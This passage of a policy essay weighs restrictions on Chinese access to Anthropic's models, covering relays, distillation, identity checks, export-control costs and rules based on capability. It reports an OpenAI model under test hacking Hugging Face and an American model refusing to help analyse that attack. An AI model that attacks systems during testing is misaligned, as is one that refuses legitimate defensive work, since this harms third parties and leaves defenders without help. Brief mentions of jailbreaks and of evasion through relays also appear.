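| Price | Often far below the official price | Low fees, but outages and checks can cost more than the discount saves | Presumably ordinary business rates | Small compared with the cost of training a model |
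| Reliability | Poor, but she can switch quickly | Poor, and its customers suffer too | Good while American suppliers remain willing to sell | A laboratory keeps answers it has collected. Either user can lose daily help with programming. |
| Secrecy | The relay reads everything, which may not be much | The relay can read code and customer records | A known supplier handles the data under a contract | A laboratory reveals its interests to a competitor. A contractor can't safely send secrets. |
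| Scale | Enough for one person | Usually enough, though it may not be the real model | Very large | Millions of exchanges, until the developer detects them |
| Legal exposure | Mainly a closed account | A closed account, and possible trouble over customer data sent abroad | Little for open purchases; a breach of contract for Claude | Closed accounts and public accusations, with a risk of US sanctions. Knowingly serving military intelligence can be illegal for an American supplier. |

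### What can friction achieve?

Restrictions can be useful even if people get around them. A developer that makes access slower, riskier and more expensive will lose some unwanted customers, and the rest will probably use its models less. This matters most for distillation, which requires many model responses. Anthropic's newer safeguards reportedly reduced the data distillers collected by at least 90 percent, which means they have to choose their prompts more carefully.

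Uncertain access also affects what people build. The Beijing founder could replace Claude Code over a weekend, but after that he would be unwise to build a product that only worked with Claude. Relays add a risk for users with confidential information, who have to trust the stranger running the relay as well as an American company. If a Chinese defence firm avoids Claude for this reason, the restrictions have kept it away quite effectively, even though it could get an account within hours.

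The restrictions often inconvenience the wrong people. The users who matter most for Anthropic's stated aims, such as preventing military use and distillation, can pay specialists to maintain their access, while freelancers, who pose little threat, can't.

Identity checks are better targeted, because their cost grows with the number of accounts. Suppose each verified account costs $50 on the black market. A freelancer would pay $50 for one, while an operation with 25,000 accounts, the number Anthropic reported for Alibaba in June, would pay $1.25 million. But Alibaba's capital spending was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC News, and $1.25 million is about twenty minutes of spending at that rate. The expense wouldn't stop a company of this size, but having to find 25,000 real people whose documents pass the checks might slow it down.

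Qian argues in ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) that the relay trade feeds criminal markets that exploit ordinary people, many of them already disadvantaged. Relays also make users harder to trace. When a developer pushes honest programmers onto relays, anyone planning a crime, from any country, can hide among more users.

Restrictions are probably most useful for models that a developer sells to very few customers. Anthropic can know every organisation with access to Mythos and notice if one starts behaving oddly. Limiting access also gives people more time to fix software flaws before open models catch up.

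### Do American companies and honest customers pay more?

Critics think the restrictions mainly hurt American suppliers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that when a government can cut off an AI service overnight, every foreign customer learns that American AI is a risk. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute similarly told Axios that export controls in general encourage "the development of alternative suppliers" every time a government uses them.

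Competitors tried to take advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that Zhipu responded to the June order with a post about a time when frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable". The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat such announcements as responses to the order. The advertising probably was a response, but the companies would presumably have released the models anyway, because training a large model takes longer than a day or two.

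Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 percent of use among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth came before the June order, and low prices and better models could explain most of it. Singapore's choice of Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its national model is more worrying for American companies, because a government is less likely than a programmer to switch models quickly.

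David Sacks publicly defended the June order, but by the end of the month he was warning that restricting access to the best American models could undercut President Trump's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

By Anthropic's own estimate, the direct loss from its ownership rule was fairly small. It is harder to estimate how many future customers will choose a Chinese model because they don't trust American access to last. The critics are probably right that this loss is real, but they haven't shown that it outweighs the benefit of keeping a model like Mythos away from hostile hackers for a few months.

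Honest customers have a stronger complaint. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase read Anthropic's terms strictly and cut off their Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude, while staff at Ant reportedly kept using it through corporate accounts. Observatorio Global UDLAP describes the banks' decision as part of a severe threat to Hong Kong's revival as a financial centre. That seems exaggerated, since bankers can use other models. Still, the restrictions aren't working as intended when customers who follow the terms lose access and some who ignore them keep it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* says more generally that restrictions "can fail to stop determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers".

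### Would rules based on capability work better?

A capability rule restricts access to a model based on what the model can do, regardless of where the customer is. Under such a rule, anyone could use an ordinary model, but only vetted organisations could use one that was unusually good at hacking.

Anthropic already does some of this with Fable and Mythos, and Fable's safeguards apply to everyone. A relay can hide that a hacker is in Beijing, but the safeguards still check her requests, and she gets the same refusal as someone in Ohio. Either of them may find a jailbreak.

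Capability rules also avoid some foolish results. Under the June order, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic couldn't use a model she may have helped build. With a capability rule, her employer would decide whether she needed access and could be trusted with it.

Safeguards that depend on the content of a request, however, can easily stop defenders, because defenders and attackers ask about the same things. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* describes how this happened to the model-sharing site Hugging Face after an OpenAI model under test hacked it. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the attack, but the model treated the request as a hacking attempt and refused. The company then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

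Capability rules also do little to achieve the other aims of the current restrictions. A laboratory can distil Claude's programming skills with a million harmless requests, and a competitor can benefit from ordinary help with its code. Limiting request volume and checking customers who seem to be collecting training data would address distillation more directly. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies from competing, the rule has to depend on who owns the customer.

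Chris McGuire wants to keep the most advanced models away from Chinese companies wherever they log in. The Next Web groups him with critics who want rules based on capability instead of corporate address, but his proposal would still require checking who owns the customer as well as what the model can do. Combining the two tests makes more sense than using either alone, because most Chinese-owned businesses could use most models, and developers could focus on checking the few customers who want the most dangerous ones.

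Location would still be useful as a clue, since checking it takes almost no effort and a mismatch can justify a closer look. But it is a poor basis for the whole policy, because it is the easiest fact about a customer to disguise and a weak indicator of who will benefit.

The hardest part of a capability rule would be keeping the threshold up to date. If anyone can download a Chinese model that hacks as well as Mythos 5, a restriction on Mythos 5 protects much less than it did at launch. Just Security supports Anthropic's suggestion of "requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Testers can evaluate a Chinese open model, as CAISI has done, but they can't recall it if it fails.

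Two US senators proposed in August 2026 that the government assess China's AI capabilities every year and compare them with America's, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). Officials would need an assessment like this to know whether a restriction was still keeping any capability from China. But a downloadable Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks about five months after Mythos 5 launched, so an annual report could easily miss the entire time the restriction was useful.
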